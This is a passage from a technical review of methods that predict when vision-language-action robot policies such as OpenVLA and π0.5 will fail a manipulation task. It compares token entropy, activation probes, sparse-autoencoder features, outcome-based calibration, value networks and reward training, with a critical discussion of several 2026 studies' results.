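| Missed grasp, then transport | Low if the image resembles a successful lift, perhaps after a short rise as the gripper closes | *INSIGHT* labelled unhelpful steps for π0-FAST but did not separate missed grasps from other errors |
| Drop | A rise if the fallen object is visible and the scene looks unfamiliar; little change if the gripper hides it | None in these surveys |
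| Stall | Constant, at whatever level it had when the arm stopped | Average entropy was near chance for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, where the arm often froze |
| Repeated motion | The same rise and fall in every cycle | None in these surveys |
| Slow drift | Little change at first, then a rise if the arm reaches an unfamiliar position | π0-FAST's arm often left the camera's view on LIBERO-10, but its entropy scores were unstable |
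| Wrong placement | Low during transport, with a possible short rise in the gripper token at release | None in these surveys |

Because the policy has no memory, greedy decoding should keep producing the same tokens with the same probabilities during a stall, as long as neither the arm nor the scene moves. Those probabilities could be high or low, so a long run of unchanged values would be a better warning than how high or low they are. Checking whether the arm is moving would be simpler still.

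Repeated motion has a similar effect. If the gripper misses, lifts and returns to the same spot, the policy sees nearly the same images in each cycle. Ten misses then have about the same mean and maximum entropy as one, so neither measure reflects the growing evidence that the attempt isn't working. This should change if each attempt pushes the object a little further away, because the images gradually become less familiar.

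The gripper token matters a lot for drops and wrong placements. Demonstrators keep the gripper closed during transport and open it at the goal, so a policy should be least certain about the gripper when the hand is close to the goal. A badly aimed placement might produce a longer period of uncertainty than a good one. Alternatively, the policy might assign a probability of 0.99 to opening the gripper when the plate is in view, and drop the bowl over the edge.

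Ta and Le's method could test several of these predictions if someone logged OpenVLA's entropy at the same time. With their 33 placement failures and 270 successes, the AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.05 if its true value were 0.5. With the 13 contact failures, the standard error would be about 0.08, so only a fairly strong signal would be detectable. The comparison would have to use the same number of steps from each episode and split the approach failures into frozen arms, wandering arms and reaches for the wrong object.

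## Evidence from inside the network

A policy's hidden activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, may contain signs of failure even when its outputs are confident, as when OpenVLA closes its gripper beside the bowl and gives the next token a probability of 0.97. To look for these signs, researchers record activations during rollouts and train small classifiers on them. The classifiers often predict failure better than the policy's outputs do, but much of their success may come from recognising the task, the elapsed time or an unfamiliar image.

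### How activations can differ when the probabilities don't

OpenVLA's last layer produces a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers. The score of each action token is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the 256 scores are $Wh$, where $W$ has 256 rows and 4,096 columns. Adding a vector $\delta$ to $h$ leaves all 256 scores unchanged if $W\delta = 0$, and such vectors span at least 4,096 − 256 = 3,840 dimensions. Two situations can therefore have different activations but the same relative probabilities for the action tokens. Imitation training does not teach the network to lower token probabilities in response to a sign of failure, unless the demonstrators also acted differently when they saw that sign.

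A linear probe is the simplest way to look for information in the activations. Researchers label each recorded step, for example 1 if a failure is close and 0 otherwise, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$r = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

is high for steps labelled 1, where $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. The policy itself doesn't change. If the probe works on new rollouts, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, although the policy may not use it.

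A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct $h$ accurately as a combination of only a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Researchers hope that using so few at once will make each feature correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a gripper holding a can.

### Steps shortly before a failure

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with ordinary images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. They recorded activations at three of the model's 32 layers while it computed the last action token, then trained linear probes to recognise steps shortly before a failure. A program set the time of failure at the first wrong-object grasp, drop or stall, or at the time limit if it detected none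 of these.

Within failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.972 for identifying the last 15 steps before the failure. This AUROC compares steps instead of rollouts. As a baseline, Mahato and Ren made small random changes to the image and measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied. This action disagreement had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. They didn't test token probability or token entropy, which could have performed differently.

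The 0.972 figure is probably far too high. The training and test episodes shared their tasks, starting arrangements and random seed, and the placement of the rectangle depended only on the seed, task, episode and step. A second run under these conditions can nearly recreate the first, so most of the test episodes may have been near-copies of training episodes. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.689 on episodes with a shifted camera image, and even these had the same starting arrangements and seed. A third change, to the colours, caused no failures, so it couldn't test the probe.

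The labels also make the probe's task easier than it sounds. The program reported a stall when the distance to the target had shrunk by less than 0.015 simulator units over 25 steps. The 15 steps before that report are inside the stall, so in these cases the probe had to recognise an arm that was already stuck. The published scores don't separate stalls from drops and wrong-object grasps.

To turn the score into warnings, Mahato and Ren set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores in episodes with ordinary images. The monitor gave 3.32 warnings per ordinary episode and 10.02 per episode with the rectangle. Some of the 3.32 may have been correct, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of the 100 ordinary episodes with no monitor interrupting it. A threshold at the 95th percentile also puts 5% of ordinary steps above it, whatever the score measures, which is 20 steps in an episode of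 400. A monitor that rarely interrupts a good attempt would need a threshold set on whole episodes.

### Warnings before the point of no return

A warning is most useful while the robot can still succeed. Rogers, Lin and Brown therefore estimated when each failure became unavoidable in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026). They collected 500 OpenVLA rollouts on LIBERO-10, of which 258 succeeded, and recorded activations at layer 0, the start of the language model. They averaged these activations over the image tokens and the last 40 steps, and trained a separate linear classifier for each time step. They also trained classifiers on the output of a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features, at most 64 active at once. On 95 held-out rollouts, the AUROC over all steps was 0.80 with the raw activations and 0.81 with the sparse features.

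To locate the point of no return, the researchers restored saved simulator states from the failed rollouts and ran the policy four more times from each. These runs sampled tokens from the policy's probabilities, because greedy decoding would have repeated the original failure. The point of no return is the earliest tested state after which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 0.1. With four runs per state, this threshold means that no run from those later states succeeded. Before the point of no return, the AUROC was 0.71 with the sparse features (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79) and 0.65 with the raw activations.

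The threshold for an alarm determines the balance between false alarms and useful warnings:

| Predicted chance of failure that triggers an alarm | Successes with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median time from alarm to that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At 20 steps per second, the median warning comes between 3.5 and 9.5 seconds ahead. In 100 OpenVLA attempts with 52 successes and 48 failures, the middle threshold would give a supervisor about 26 useful warnings and 13 false alarms, and 22 failures would pass the point of no return without an alarm.

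The estimate of the point of no return is rough. A state with a true recovery rate of 25% would still produce four failures in a row 32% of the time. Runs that start late can also fail because time runs out, so Rogers and colleagues left out failures whose point of no return came after step 420. The 0.71 is based on 25 failures.

In one rollout under greedy decoding, the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but it came free in some of the runs with sampled tokens. The policy must therefore have assigned some probability to tokens other than the most probable one. One or two per cent per token might be enough over hundreds of steps, however, so the policy could still have looked confident while it was stuck.

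### Task identity and elapsed time

OpenVLA's success rate in these rollouts ranged from 12% for putting both moka pots on the stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. Ranking rollouts only by their task's failure rate would give an AUROC of 0.70. The 25 failures in the test before the point of no return may come from a different mix of tasks, but a classifier that had only learned to recognise the task could plausibly reach 0.71.

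Elapsed time can inflate the AUROC over all steps. Suppose every success lasts 280 steps and every failure lasts 520. The step number alone would then have an AUROC of 0.73, because only failures contribute steps after 280. The classifiers' scores can reflect this difference even if the activations are uninformative, because each classifier learns the failure rate among rollouts that reach its step. Rogers and colleagues removed this advantage from the comparison before the point of no return by matching the times of successes and failures.

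A robot can use elapsed time to predict failure while it works. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early-warning methods for robots, treats elapsed time as legitimate information rather than leakage in the evaluation. But if elapsed time alone predicts failure as well as a probe does, the probe's score isn't evidence that the network represents failure.

In OpenVLA's input, the image patches come before the instruction, and the language model can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones. The image-token activations in this study therefore contain no information about the instruction or the chosen action tokens. The probe's success with these activations shows that the camera image helps predict failure. If someone changed the instruction but not the scene, the probe's first score would stay the same, and later scores could change only in response to the arm's visible movements.

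Some individual features have the same weakness. Rogers and colleagues examined the 30 rollouts in which each feature was most strongly active. For three of the features they linked to failure, all 30 rollouts came from the moka pot task and 29 had failed. OpenVLA failed 44 of its 50 attempts at that task, so 30 attempts chosen at random would include about 26 failures. Finding some features with 29 among 2,048 is not surprising. Feature 480 is more interesting because the 29 failures in its top 30 came from four different tasks. It was often highly active while the arm was nearly stationary beside an object it had to move.

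Testing on new tasks is a good way to find out how much a detector depends on familiar ones. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, did this with π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, both continuous-output policies. Their measure is the share of failures detected before they become apparent, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score at most about 20%. These are the results for π0.5 on LIBERO-10:

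| Detector | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.7% | 40.2% |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | 73.1% | 24.2% |
| LSTM detector from *SAFE* | 75.5% | 34.9% |
| Detector by Podolinsky and colleagues | 75.1% | 47.9% |

Both distance methods check whether the current activations are closer to those from failed or from successful training rollouts. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. On new tasks, all four detectors lost much of their advantage over guessing. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their own detector only on the part of each failed rollout that came before the failure, so that it wouldn't learn what a scene looks like afterwards. This may have helped it on new tasks, but its score still fell by more than a third.

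### Unfamiliar situations that do no harm

A probe might also respond to an unfamiliar image, whether or not the robot is about to fail. Keller and colleagues studied this possibility with SmolVLA, a continuous-output policy. They stored the activations from its training demonstrations and scored a new activation vector $z$ by

$$u(z) = 1 - c^\top (C + \lambda I)^{-1} c$$

Here $c$ lists how similar $z$ is to each stored vector, from 1 for identical vectors to nearly 0 for distant ones. $C$ contains the similarities among the stored vectors, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The formula has no term for success or failure. With one stored vector and a negligible $\lambda$, the score is $1 - c^2$, which is 0 at the stored vector, 0.75 where the similarity has fallen to 0.5, and close to 1 far from it.

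Across tasks, this score predicted success less well than the number of demonstrations each task had. Two versions of the score had rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.75 between low unfamiliarity and a task's success rate, compared with 0.82 for the demonstration count. Before SmolVLA received extra demonstrations, it had none for seven of the ten tasks and nearly always failed them, so any score that separated those seven from the other three would have correlated well with success.

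Within a task, the same scores predicted failure from the starting observation with AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.61. Scores based on disagreement between two policies did no better, at 0.54 and 0.55, and entropy-based scores were near or below chance. Prediction is difficult partly because the starting observation doesn't determine the outcome. After ten rounds of extra demonstrations, 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated runs from the same start.

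Keller and colleagues then deliberately changed the images, instructions and scenes. Larger changes in the score generally came with larger drops in the success rate, but there were many exceptions. Mild image noise raised the score for the wrist camera without any observed drop in success. Some changes that the score detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the policy fail every time. Some scene changes were harder to detect but lowered the success rate by about 40 points. A monitor that treats every unfamiliar input as a sign of failure would therefore interrupt many attempts that would have succeeded and miss some that would fail.

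In one test especially relevant to misread instructions, they paired a familiar scene with a familiar instruction from another task, whose objects were absent from the scene. Scores computed separately for the image and the instruction stayed at 0.50, because neither was new. A score from the layers that generate the movement, which combine the two inputs, perfectly separated these pairs from normal ones. So a policy's activations can show that the scene and the instruction don't match. A feasible counterfactual instruction, which involves an object that is present, might be harder to detect. The score also can't show which object the arm will reach for.

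### Does the network represent the failure?

The missed-grasp example depends on the network representing an empty gripper above the bowl's usual place in nearly the same way as a successful lift, which doesn't always happen. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a failed episode in which the feature for closing the gripper became active early, but the features for "near the bowl" and "bowl grasped" never did. A feature for moving down switched on and off while the arm hovered above the table. This single episode illustrates how a failed grasp could be visible inside a network that keeps issuing familiar movements.

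*ProbeAct* (2026) compares a policy's internal information with its movement more directly. In 300 simulated episodes with rearranged objects, a probe estimated the target's position from OpenVLA-OFT's hidden activations. In failed episodes, the probe's average error was 10.4 centimetres, while the gripper first closed 34.9 centimetres from the target. The network therefore contained more accurate information about the target's position than the arm's movement suggested. But the probe was also less accurate in failed episodes than in successful ones, where its error was only 3.4 centimetres, and an error of 10 centimetres would be enough to miss many objects.

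In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a linear probe could distinguish steps before a failure from steps during or after it, using different parts of π0.5. They kept each rollout entirely in the training set or the test set. The probe did best on the hidden activations just before the output, with an AUROC of 0.83, and less well on the visual features and the predicted movements. Some of the information was therefore easier for a linear probe to find in the activations than in the movements they produced. This fits the idea that a policy's activations can contain signs of failure that its output doesn't express. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the probe detects a fallen object or an empty gripper, which any observer could see.

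Yu and colleagues added a small trained module that, around the start of a failure, shifted the policy's hidden activations towards those from successful rollouts. The average success rate on four simulated tasks rose from 49.5% to 60.5%. The same module trained only on demonstrations reached 49.25%, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. Like Chen and colleagues' swaps of internal vectors, this experiment shows that the policy's activations affect what the arm does. It doesn't show that the policy uses the particular direction that the linear probe found. Mahato and Ren, who changed no activations, make the same point about their own probe.

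Confidence measured inside the network may also indicate failure. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes to read the direction of movement from π0.5's activations. The confidence of these probes was the strongest failure signal they examined, while probes for the gripper's state were weaker. A comparison with control probes trained on random labels showed that meaningful labels mattered. The confidence is that of the added probe, because π0.5 has no token probabilities.

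The best-supported conclusion is that a policy's activations often contain signs of trouble that its movements don't show, but that part of the probes' high scores comes from recognising tasks, times and situations. None of these studies properly tested OpenVLA's confident failures. A proper test would need to select failed rollouts whose token entropy matched that of successes at the same task and time, then check whether a probe trained on different tasks could still separate the two groups.

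### Combining feature distance with action consistency

Because unfamiliar activations and erratic movements can occur separately, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, monitor both. They tested the method on π0.5 and X-VLA, two continuous-output policies, and needed no failed rollouts to build it. One detector computes the Mahalanobis distance between the current last-layer activations and those from the training data:

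$$s = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training activations and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. It can respond to an unfamiliar state even if the arm is moving smoothly. The other detector, a simpler relative of STAC, can respond to a policy that keeps changing its plan in a familiar-looking scene. An alarm from either one counts as a detected failure.

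The feature distance tended to work better when the robot repeated an action in a loop or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene. Action consistency worked better when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. On the altered LIBERO tasks, combining the two gave X-VLA the best score on a measure that penalises both late detection and false alarms (0.18, where lower is better, against 0.20 for feature distance and 0.27 for action consistency). For π0.5, action consistency alone scored slightly better than the combination (0.46 against 0.47).

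Episode length may contribute to results like these. Li and colleagues tested the consistency score from *VLA-FAIL* on OpenVLA-OFT and found that it was no longer reliably better than guessing when they compared only the first five predictions. They did not check whether other published evaluations have the same problem.

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures in which both the activations and the movements look normal, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. They suggest adding a vision-language model to check whether the robot is following its instruction.

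## Experiments that train or score actions by outcome

If token probabilities do not reflect progress because imitation training does not use outcomes, then training on outcomes should change those probabilities. In one experiment, researchers retrain OpenVLA so that its tokens become less probable in failing attempts. Other researchers leave the policy unchanged and train a second network to score its actions based on how attempts ended.

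### Lowering confidence in failed attempts

In *CalVLA*, Godwin adapted OpenVLA with pairs of moments, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt at the same task. The confidence score is the mean probability of the seven selected tokens:

$$c(o) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \max_k p_d(k \mid o)$$

where $p_d(k \mid o)$ is the probability of bin $k$ in action dimension $d$. Training penalises the policy unless its confidence at the successful moment, $o^+$, exceeds its confidence at the failed one, $o^-$, by at least 0.2:

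$$\mathcal{L} = \left[\max\left(0,\; 0.2 - c(o^+) + c(o^-)\right)\right]^2$$

If the policy starts with a confidence of 0.90 at the successful moment and 0.94 at the failed one, the bracket contains 0.24 and the loss is 0.058. If training moves the two values to 0.95 and 0.80, the loss falls to 0.0025. The loss reaches zero once the gap is 0.2.

Two moments can form a pair if the fractions of their attempts completed differ by no more than 0.02. Step 224 of a 280-step success could pair with step 416 of a 520-step failure, since both are 80% of the way through. At that point the successful arm may be placing its second object while the failing arm still hovers over the first. Godwin notes that the pairing doesn't match physical progress. The pairing does remove one shortcut, because lowering confidence throughout a hard task would lower it for both moments in every pair and leave the loss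 unchanged.

Failed moments came only from the last 130 steps of an attempt. Attempts were limited to 520 steps, so nearly all pairs came from the final quarter, when a failing attempt has usually been going wrong for a long time.

Godwin split the 500 starting arrangements of LIBERO-10 without regard to outcome, assigning 350 to training, 50 to validation and 100 to the final test (35, 5 and 10 from each task). The training attempts yielded 11,378 pairs. Three training runs each went through the pairs once, updating only small matrices added to OpenVLA's attention layers.

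For the test, Godwin averaged each attempt's confidence up to step 130 and up to step 260, calculated an AUROC at each point, and took the mean of the two. Before adaptation, a score based on the least certain of the seven dimensions had an AUROC of 0.4485. After adaptation, the same score reached 0.7327, and the mean over dimensions, which the loss trained, reached 0.7392. Task success fell from 58% to an average of 55%, with 58, 54 and 53 successes out of 100 in the three runs.

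### How large the improvement is

Godwin also trained three probes on the original policy's activations, using the same kind of outcome labels. The probes don't change the robot's behaviour, so task success stays at 58%. Their results on the validation arrangements make the comparison less clear than it appears from the test results. The first validation figure below is derived from the published difference between the original and adapted policies.

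| Score | AUROC, 50 validation arrangements | AUROC, 100 test arrangements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original OpenVLA, least certain dimension | 0.560 | 0.449 |
| Adapted OpenVLA, mean over dimensions | 0.630 | 0.739 |
| Linear probe | 0.703 | 0.644 |
| Small network, current step | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| Small network, average of last 25 steps | 0.738 | 0.621 |

On the test arrangements, adaptation beat the linear probe by 0.096, but the 95% interval runs from −0.011 to 0.202, so the difference could be due to chance. On the validation arrangements, all three probes outperformed the adapted policy. Anyone who only needs a failure detector has little reason to retrain the policy, since a probe with 4,097 parameters may work as well and can't make the robot worse at its task.

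The improvement over the original confidence also varies, from 0.29 on the test set (interval 0.18 to 0.40) to 0.07 on the validation set (interval −0.08 to 0.23). Part of the difference comes from the baseline. With 42 failures and 58 successes, an uninformative score would have a standard error of about 0.06, so the baseline's 0.449 is compatible with guessing. The improvement on the test set is convincing, but its size is uncertain.

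### Was the training objective the cause?

*CalVLA* is good evidence that OpenVLA's probabilities can separate failures from successes with its existing architecture and token format. One pass through 11,378 outcome comparisons changed the ranking. One would expect this if the original probabilities were uninformative because imitation training never used outcomes.

Adaptation changed the robot's movements as well as its confidence, so this isn't a clean test of that explanation. The adapted policy visits different states, and it may fail in ways that are easier to detect. Running the adapted network on the images recorded during the original policy's attempts would hold the states fixed, but Godwin doesn't report this comparison. The experiments also don't include a policy adapted on the same pairs with shuffled outcome labels, which would show how much of the change depends on the outcomes.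 All the results come from one OpenVLA checkpoint on one simulated benchmark with greedy decoding.

Confidence could change without affecting the robot's movements. If two tokens' scores differ by 3, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.95. Halving all the scores lowers this to 0.82, but greedy decoding still picks the same token. However, the adapters could also change which token has the highest score. Godwin suggests this as one possible reason for the drop in task success. Another is that the loss may lower the probability of good movements because they occurred in failed attempts.

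A penalty for departing from the original policy's probabilities might have protected task success. Godwin tried training without a penalty and with five penalty strengths, running each setting three times. Average success on the validation arrangements was highest without the penalty, at 57%, and ranged from 48% to 55% with it. The AUROC fluctuated as the penalty grew, falling from 0.63 with no penalty to 0.48 with the weakest and returning to 0.63 with a stronger one. Fifty arrangements are too few to establish the penalty's effect. The selected model was trained without the penalty, so nothing in its loss kept its token probabilities close to the demonstrators' frequencies.

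### Learning a value estimate from token probabilities

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a recurrent network to estimate the value function from the policy's action probabilities alone, without changing the policy. For OpenVLA, the network receives the ten highest probabilities in each action dimension, or 70 numbers per step.

The usual way to train such a network is to label every step with the final outcome. Temporal-difference learning instead uses the prediction at the next step as the target, and uses the outcome only at the end:

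$$G(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(f_\theta(h_t) - f_{\theta^-}(h_{t+1})\right)^2 + \left(f_\theta(h_T) - y\right)^2$$

Here $f_\theta(h_t)$ is the predicted chance of success given the history $h_t$, and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The targets come from $f_{\theta^-}$, an older copy of the network whose weights are periodically replaced with the current ones, so that the targets don't shift with every update.

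Suppose the network predicts 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20 at three successive steps, and the attempt then fails. Ordinary training moves all three predictions towards 0. The temporal-difference update moves 0.70 towards 0.60, 0.60 towards 0.20, and only the last prediction towards 0. Over many attempts, information about outcomes spreads backwards to earlier steps. The target for a good approach also reflects how similar attempts turned out, so the approach isn't labelled a failure just because the robot then missed the grasp.

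The table gives AUROCs for tasks that were not in the network's training data. Both trained networks use the policy's token outputs, and all values are averages over 21 random splits of the tasks.

| Policy and setting | Average entropy | Network trained on final outcomes | Network trained with temporal differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
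| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, almost all the gain over entropy comes from training on outcomes, and the temporal-difference update adds very little. The update matters more on the WidowX arm. Every attempt there lasted exactly 50 steps, so episode length can't explain the result. Neither network did well on the Franka arm.

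The benefit of temporal-difference training is clearer in the Brier score, where lower is better. On the WidowX arm, the network trained on final outcomes scored 0.344 on new tasks. Always predicting the overall success rate of 46% would score about 0.25, so the network's probabilities were less accurate than that constant guess, although they ranked attempts better than chance. Temporal-difference training lowered the score to 0.192.

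OpenVLA's original probabilities therefore contained information about success that average entropy does not capture, but the pattern transferred poorly to a different robot. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied the network trained on LIBERO-10 to the WidowX arm, its AUROC fell to 0.54 and its Brier score rose to 0.413.

For policies without token probabilities, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes more sparingly. It first trains a small network on successful demonstrations to measure how familiar the policy's internal state is at a given stage. The network learns to predict a random list of +1s and −1s assigned to each recorded state. If 100 similar states have different random lists, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. For a state that occurs only once, the best prediction is its own list, so large outputs indicate unfamiliar states.

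A simple curve, fitted to labelled successes and failures, then converts this score into a chance of success. The curve can correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, but it normally keeps attempts in the same order, so the outcome labels can't move a failure in a familiar-looking state below a success in a less familiar-looking one.

### Choosing actions by predicted outcome

A robot can also use a value estimate to choose its next movement. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled ten candidate movements from OpenVLA at each step, simulated the result of each, and executed the one with the highest predicted chance of success. They sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which flattens the probabilities, so probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 become 0.91 and 0.09.

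Using a value network to search over possible movements raised average success to 55% on three LIBERO-10 tasks the network had not seen. The paper gives the improvement over ordinary OpenVLA as 13% in one place and 15% in another. A network trained on final outcomes reached 50%. Searching only when the predicted risk was high cut the extra computation by almost half but slightly lowered success. The method needs a simulator to try each movement before the robot makes it, so it can't run directly on a physical arm without a model that predicts what the movement will do.

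The gain means that OpenVLA often assigned some probability to a better movement than the one it would normally have chosen. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how far this goes for whole attempts. They ran OpenVLA on tasks from LIBERO and SIMPLER, another simulated benchmark, and the continuous-output policy π0.5 on tasks from a third, RoboTwin. They made 50 attempts per task with randomly sampled actions. If $c$ of the 50 succeed, the chance that a random group of $k$ attempts contains at least one success is

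$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{50-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{50}{k}$$

The average success rate across tasks rose from 33% with one attempt to 92% with 32. For putting soup and sauce in a basket, it rose from 64% with one attempt to 96% with four, but for stacking cubes it rose from 2% with one attempt to 50% with 32.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the policies can often produce successful behaviour but can't identify it beforehand. This conclusion is reasonable for tasks with moderate success rates but less impressive for stacking cubes, because 32 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, would include at least one success about 48% of the time. Successes are also counted per task, so if the starting arrangements varied between attempts, some of the gain came from easier arrangements rather than better choices by the policy.

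### How confident the failed attempts could have been

A policy can be confident in every token and still fail on one attempt and succeed on another, because each attempt contains so many tokens. An OpenVLA attempt of 400 steps has 2,800. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.999 at every position, the probability of sampling it every time would be $0.999^{2800}$, or about 0.06. The other 94% of attempts would depart from the most probable sequence at least once, and a departure during a grasp could determine whether the attempt succeeds.

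The failures could also have begun at a token where the policy was visibly uncertain, such as one where it was evenly split between two ways of gripping a mug. Repeated attempts would then also produce both successes and failures. The 92% figure shows only that the policies did not put all their probability on courses of action that fail. It doesn't show whether token entropy was high in the failed attempts, and for π0.5 there is no token entropy to measure.

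Researchers could restart OpenVLA many times from the same state and compare the token probabilities where successful and failed attempts first separate. A monitor might detect the separation if it usually came at a token with a probability near 0.5, but if it came from tokens with probabilities of 0.01, the failures could still look confident.

Xie and colleagues built an evaluator to pick out the better actions. In simulation, they explored many sequences of actions proposed by a policy and recorded the rewards that followed. They then trained a model with five output heads to predict the reward from an observation, an instruction and a proposed action. At run time, the robot executes the candidate $a$ with the highest value of

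$$\mu(a) - \lambda_1\,\sigma(a) + \lambda_2 \log p(a)$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction of the five heads, $\sigma$ is their disagreement and $p$ is a prior that can reflect how often the policy proposes similar actions. The formula keeps predicted outcome and likelihood separate. Suppose the heads agree, $\lambda_2$ is 0.1, and the policy proposes one action 70% of the time and another 20% of the time. If their predicted rewards are 0.30 and 0.60, their scores are 0.26 and 0.44, so the robot takes the less common action.

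This raised π0.5's average success on 12 RoboTwin tasks from 62.7% to 67.8%, and π0's success on four simulated tasks from 38.5% to 50.7%. On a real two-armed robot, success over five tasks rose from 42.8% to 55.6%. These gains are much smaller than the jump from 33% to 92%. The benchmarks differ, but a gap would also be expected because pass@32 counts successes after they happen, while the evaluator must predict them before the robot moves.

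### What reward training does to token probabilities

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, using rewards from its own attempts. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs a group of attempts at the same task and gives each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. It then calculates an advantage for each attempt,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative.

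If seven of ten attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.65 and each failure has an advantage of −1.53. If only one succeeds, these values are 3.0 and −0.33. The tokens of a rare success in a difficult scene therefore get the largest boost, which may leave the policy confident in the best movement it has found even though that movement seldom works. If all ten attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Reward training favours actions that do better than the alternatives, but it doesn't require token probabilities to equal the chance of success.

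Bagaria, Grampurohit and Verma (2026) report the closest measurement in *Learn Where Outcomes Diverge*. They applied GRPO to a version of OpenVLA-OFT that samples action tokens, unlike the regression version that Fang and colleagues tested with counterfactual instructions. Training started from a policy with one demonstration per task and raised success to about 98% on three LIBERO suites, but token entropy hardly changed from start to end.

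Success can rise without a change in entropy if training changes which token is most probable, for instance by swapping two tokens' probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that imitation training had already made the policy's distributions narrow, and that GRPO mainly shifted probability between existing options. Their training settings may also have contributed, since these included a small entropy bonus and a sampling temperature of 1.6 for actions.

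Training mainly on the high-entropy parts of an attempt was meant to save computation, but these did not match the parts where successful and failed attempts diverged. Entropy also varied a lot between attempts at the same stage of the same task. Directly comparing the movements in successes and failures worked better. This method mostly selected the moments just before and during a grasp, and training on the 19% of movement chunks it selected matched the final success rate of training on all of them. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chunks levelled off at about 78%.

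In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT's attempts grew steadily more alike during GRPO training on LIBERO-Object. They compared videos of whole attempts, not token probabilities, so this doesn't contradict the entropy result. Attempts could become more alike because more of them succeed, while the policy remains just as uncertain about details that don't affect the outcome.

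Entropy also doesn't change in one consistent direction when language models are trained on rewards. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reward training that sharply lowers entropy, and finds that larger drops are associated with worse calibration. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports that entropy rises sharply when training breaks down and rewards collapse. Both papers study text generation, where errors don't physically change the model's surroundings, so they are weak evidence about robot arms.

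Some reward training produces a value estimate, which is a prediction of future reward separate from the token probabilities. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* trained the autoregressive OpenVLA with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs such an estimate. A small added network computes it from the policy's hidden activations at the first action token. The estimate and the token probabilities therefore rely on most of the same layers, but the estimate can be low when the probabilities are high.

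There appears to be no published test of whether token confidence tracks success after an autoregressive robot policy has trained on task reward. The entropy measurements by Bagaria and colleagues don't answer this question, because average entropy could stay the same while entropy rose in failed attempts and fell in successful ones. A test on ordinary LIBERO tasks would produce few failures. At a 98% success rate, 500 attempts would include about ten failures, so the AUROC of an uninformative score would have a standard error of about 0.09. Harder or altered scenes would produce more failures. Giving the same recorded images to the policy from before and after reward training would show how its token probabilities had changed.
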